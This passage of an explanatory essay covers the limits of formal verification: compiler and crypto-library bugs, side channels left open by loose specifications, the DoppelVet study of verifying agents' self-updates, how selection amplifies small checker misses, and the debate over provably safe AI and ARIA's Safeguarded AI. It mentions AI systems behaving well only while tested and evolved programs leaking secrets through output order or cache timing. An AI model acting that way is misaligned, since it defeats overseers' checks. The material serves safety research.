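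To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes of memory. If a file gives *n* as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest unsigned 64-bit integer, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program tries to read far more data into them. A malicious 156-byte file can trigger this.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that none of the known problems in CompCert, a verified C compiler, were in the verified parts, and that most were in the final step, which prints the assembly instructions.

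People disagree about how far bugs are confined to unverified code. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that, in the company's experience with cryptographic libraries, including its own libcrux, bugs appeared in unverified code while large verified components stayed free of them. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in verified specification and proof code, and included a wrong constant and a false proof. The label "verified" may therefore be misleading even for the code it covers.

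Fonseca and colleagues suggest concentrating tests on the interfaces between proved and unproved code. These interfaces total only a few hundred lines, and the toolkit they built for this could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The tests should use the real outside system where possible. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes an error that stayed hidden because the formal model, the code and an emulator all matched. Testing against a production sandbox exposed it.

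Like a shield, a wrong assumption can also lead a search to remove a safeguard. If the simulated network never delivers a message twice, a search that favours short programs will tend to delete the code that discards duplicates. The proof still succeeds because the model has no duplicates either.

### Freedom that a specification leaves open

Even when every assumption is true, a specification may allow several behaviours, and some of them may be harmful. Chlipala's essay *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* illustrates this with an email server. An employee asks for a list of messages. The specification requires every message to appear but allows any order, which lets the server use whichever order is fastest. But the server could also choose the order based on what it finds in the boss's inbox.

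Ten messages can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, so the order of one list can convey 21 bits of information about the boss's mail, enough for three letters of text. A server that leaked information this way would still satisfy its specification.

Fixing the order closes this leak, but the time the server takes to answer may also depend on the boss's inbox. Even if the designer makes the total time constant, the timing of the server's memory writes may still depend on the inbox, and a spy who rents space on the same machine might detect that. Such indirect leaks are called *side channels*. To exclude them, a designer can require *noninterference*, which means that an outsider must observe exactly the same thing in any two situations that differ only in their secrets. The designer has to list what an outsider can observe, and anything missing from the list remains a possible leak.

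The earlier specification for cache rules has the same weakness, because it requires only that the rule halt and name an item in the cache. If two customers share the cache, an evolved rule could evict one customer's items whenever the other requests a particular page. The first customer could then detect those requests by timing their own. Even LRU leaks a little information in a shared cache, so the safest design gives each customer a separate part of the cache.

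An email server can have one fixed behaviour, but a compiler needs some freedom to find better code, and so does an evolutionary search. Chlipala proposes that the designer define a set of deterministic functions, each known to be safe and dependent only on information that need not stay secret. The system may pick any function in the set, but must then keep to it. Chlipala's group has used a similar rule to prove that compilers do not introduce timing leaks.

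Under the loose specification, the email server chooses a new order for every request and can leak 21 bits each time. If it instead chooses one of 1,024 functions once, it can leak at most 10 bits in total, or none if it chooses before it has access to any secrets. But an evolutionary system chooses again each time it adopts a new version, so one that picks a new function every day could leak up to 10 bits a day. The search should therefore have no access to secrets.

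Writing the menu is the hard part. For cache rules, a good start would be a grammar whose formulas can read only one customer's data. Chlipala also imagines a menu of very different designs for future factories that all respect human rights, but does not explain how anyone would show that they do.

### Updates that look the same to the verifier

A check can also fail because it receives too little information. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that keep updates to their own programs or memories. In one of its simulated worlds, an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. The system's existing verifier receives only the reward and the number of steps. Four updates each earned a reward of 50 in five steps, but two of them displaced the sushi, so no rule that uses only those two numbers can tell the safe updates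 from the harmful ones.

DoppelVet adds a comparison before the agent keeps an update:

1. It searches for an alternative update that gives the existing verifier exactly the same numbers but visibly behaves differently.
2. It runs both updates from the same starting state.
3. A language model sees both runs and rates the risk of the proposed update compared with the alternative. It does this twice, with the runs in opposite orders, because models tend to be influenced by which one comes first.
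4. Depending on the average rating, the system keeps the update, rejects it or abstains. It also abstains if it finds no suitable alternative. An abstention leaves the agent unchanged.

Duan and colleagues measured the chance that a verifier gives a random harmful update a higher risk rating than a random safe one. Guessing would score 0.5. Across nine language models, the average rose from 0.762 to 0.940 in the simulated worlds, and from 0.681 to 0.826 for memories in customer-service agents.

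They also ran 464 starting programs through ten rounds of self-updating and counted the runs that became less safe than their starting program at any point.

| Who approves each update | Runs that became less safe at some point | Runs still less safe at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The existing verifier alone | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| A language model that judges each update by itself | 10.78% | 4.74% |
| Four critics that judge each update by itself | 6.68% | 3.88% |
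| DoppelVet | 0.43% | 0% |

The last row amounts to two runs out of 464. DoppelVet kept about 90% of the safe updates it had a chance to keep, so it did not get this result by rejecting everything.

Much of the benefit comes from showing a model what the agent did, and the strongest models benefit less from comparing updates. In the simulated worlds, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.994 when it judged updates one at a time and 0.996 when it compared them. Comparing updates raised its score more in the customer-service tasks, from 0.895 to 0.937.

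DoppelVet's results are also weaker when it has to choose memories for new conversations. Agents with memories it selected broke a rule in 34 of 176 conversations, compared with 40 for the existing verifier. In a related test, DoppelVet chose the safer memory in 17 of 28 pairs that differed in safety, and random choice would do at least that well about one time in six. Comparing a pair also can't show that an update is safe, because both members may be harmful.

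### Programs that are safe alone and unsafe together

Suppose a server has 100 gigabytes of memory, and each of three evolved programs comes with a proof that it never uses more than 40. Each program passes a check against the server's limit, and any two can run safely together, so testing every pair will reveal no problem. But all three together can need 120 gigabytes, which is more than the server has.

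Dividing a shared quota in advance solves this problem. If each of the three programs is proved to use at most 33 gigabytes, the proofs together guarantee that the server stays within its limit, and the search can replace one program without rechecking the others. The division may waste memory when one program needs more than its share and another needs less. As with Khan's shared budgets, the system also has to enforce the division correctly at run time.

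Some conflicts don't involve a quantity that a designer can divide. Suppose one evolved program deletes files from a disk once an archive has a copy, and another deletes archived copies after a year. Every file survives somewhere if only one of these programs runs, but eventually disappears if both do. The gate can catch this only if each contract states what its program depends on other programs to do. The disk program depends on the archive keeping its copies, and the archive program's contract doesn't guarantee that, so the gate can reject the combination by comparing the two contracts.

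Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, because 20 programs form 190 pairs but more than a million groups. In an evolutionary system, the combinations also change whenever the search adopts a new version of any program. The gate therefore has to check that the new version still has every property that other programs rely on, including any that the old version had only by accident.

### Why selection magnifies small gaps

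A check that misses few faulty programs can still do badly when a search chooses among the programs that pass. Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates, and 100 of them are faulty because they violate the designer's true goal. The check catches each faulty candidate with 98% probability and accepts all the good ones. On average, it accepts two faulty programs and 9,900 good ones, so a random pick from the accepted programs would be faulty about once in 5,000 tries.

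But a search picks the candidate with the highest score. If misses are independent, the chance that the check catches all 100 violators is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so there is an 87% chance that at least one passes. If the violation raises the score, the search will pick that candidate. A random candidate that passed the check would therefore violate the goal about once in 5,000 cases, but the best-scoring one would do so almost nine times in ten. The selected candidate may also become a parent, and then far more than 1% of the next generation will violate the goal.

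To reduce the chance that at least one of the 100 violators passes from 87% to 1%, the check's miss rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.01%. Adding a different check that also has a 2% miss rate is probably easier. If the two checks make independent mistakes, each violator has a 0.04% chance of passing both, and the chance that at least one of the 100 passes both is about 4%.

However, two checks that share a specification will both miss whatever it omits. If the specification doesn't cover memory leaks, neither check will reject a candidate for leaking memory. The extra check should therefore use different evidence, as Heimdall does by checking source code as well as compiled code. Keeping one check out of the search and applying it only to finalists also helps, because the search can't adapt to that check's weaknesses unless the designer keeps restarting the search until something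 passes.

Another remedy is to select less aggressively, for example by picking at random from the top tenth of accepted candidates. That group has about 990 members, of which on average at most two are violators, so the chance of picking a violator is at most about 0.2%. Jessica Taylor has studied this type of rule under the name *quantilizer*. The chosen candidate will tend to score somewhat lower, which may be acceptable if the best candidates have similar scores.

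### Can proofs rule out harm in the physical world?

Some researchers want to use formal verification to control AI systems far more capable than a cache rule. In a 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible. They proposed that computer chips should run only programs that carry safety proofs, and that machines such as drones and DNA synthesisers should not operate without such a proof.

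*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors, sets out a general framework with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. Its main argument for proofs is that tests are least reliable where the danger is greatest. An attacker may find an input that no tester tried, and an AI system that recognises a test may behave well only while being tested.

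Critics object that a proof applies to symbols, and that nobody has a model of the world precise enough to prove things about. Engineers used formal tools to check the logic of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain design errors in the computer, but it did not prove that the rover would land safely, because that also depended on the atmosphere, the terrain and the hardware. Developers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but none has proved that its cars will not crash.

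Biology is harder still, because proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of everything it might do in a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified bacterium. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likens the requirements for such proofs to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

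One reply from supporters is that the 2024 framework requires a bound on the risk, based on a model that includes uncertainty, and not certainty about the world. A cautious model can overestimate a danger without simulating every cell. This is a fair answer to the demand for perfect models, although the 2023 paper uses much stronger language. But a model cautious enough to be safe may also rule out many harmless sequences.

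A bound is also only as reliable as the model behind it. Suppose a proof shows that, if the model is right, the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million. If experts think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way, the overall risk could still be about 1%, and changing that would take better evidence for the model, since a better proof would hardly affect it.

Supporters also reply that past use of formal methods is a poor guide to the future. Engineers rarely used them when proofs took years of expert work, but AI reduces that work, and future attackers will be more capable too. Besides, many useful safeguards need only a proof about code. The table separates such proofs from the further claims needed to conclude that no harm can occur.

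| What a proof about code could establish | What would still have to be true |
|---|---|
| A DNA synthesiser makes a sequence only if a screening service has signed it | The service never signs a dangerous sequence, and nobody replaces the machine's controller |
| A drone's software never gives a command to enter a forbidden zone | The map and the position sensor are accurate, and wind does not carry the drone off course |
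| A valve controller never opens the valve when the reading is above 93 litres | The reading is correct, and the inflow never exceeds 2 litres a second |

Current methods can establish the claims in the left column, at least for small programs. The claims on the right need measurements, inspections and physical security, and a proof about the code makes none of them more likely to be true. For example, the risk that someone steals a synthesiser and fits a new controller has to be managed with locks and licences. A proof does make the list of things to investigate shorter and more explicit.

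The supporters' prediction about proofs has largely come true since 2024. OSS-Verify's proofs about compiled programs are typically about 600,000 lines long, and people need to review almost none of them. Evidence for guarantees about the physical world has not grown in the same way.

The largest attempt to produce such evidence was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple initially directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Another aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against a model of the world.

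In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a funding round for specialised machine-learning systems and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have the needed abilities.

ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus, according to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Existing projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, were to continue to their scheduled end. Nora Ammann became director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

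In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 also states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will come to depend on specifications and assumptions. The plan therefore includes tools that help people examine both, and monitors that check whether a running system's observations still fit the model.

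ARIA said it made these changes because AI was progressing quickly and powerful models were being released openly. It did not conclude that guarantees about physical systems are impossible, and the tools are still meant to cover them. But when the programme ends in 2027, its main effort will have gone into software, where the case for proofs was already strongest. Its 2026 funding call invited some teams to verify security-critical components and others to test those components by attacking them.
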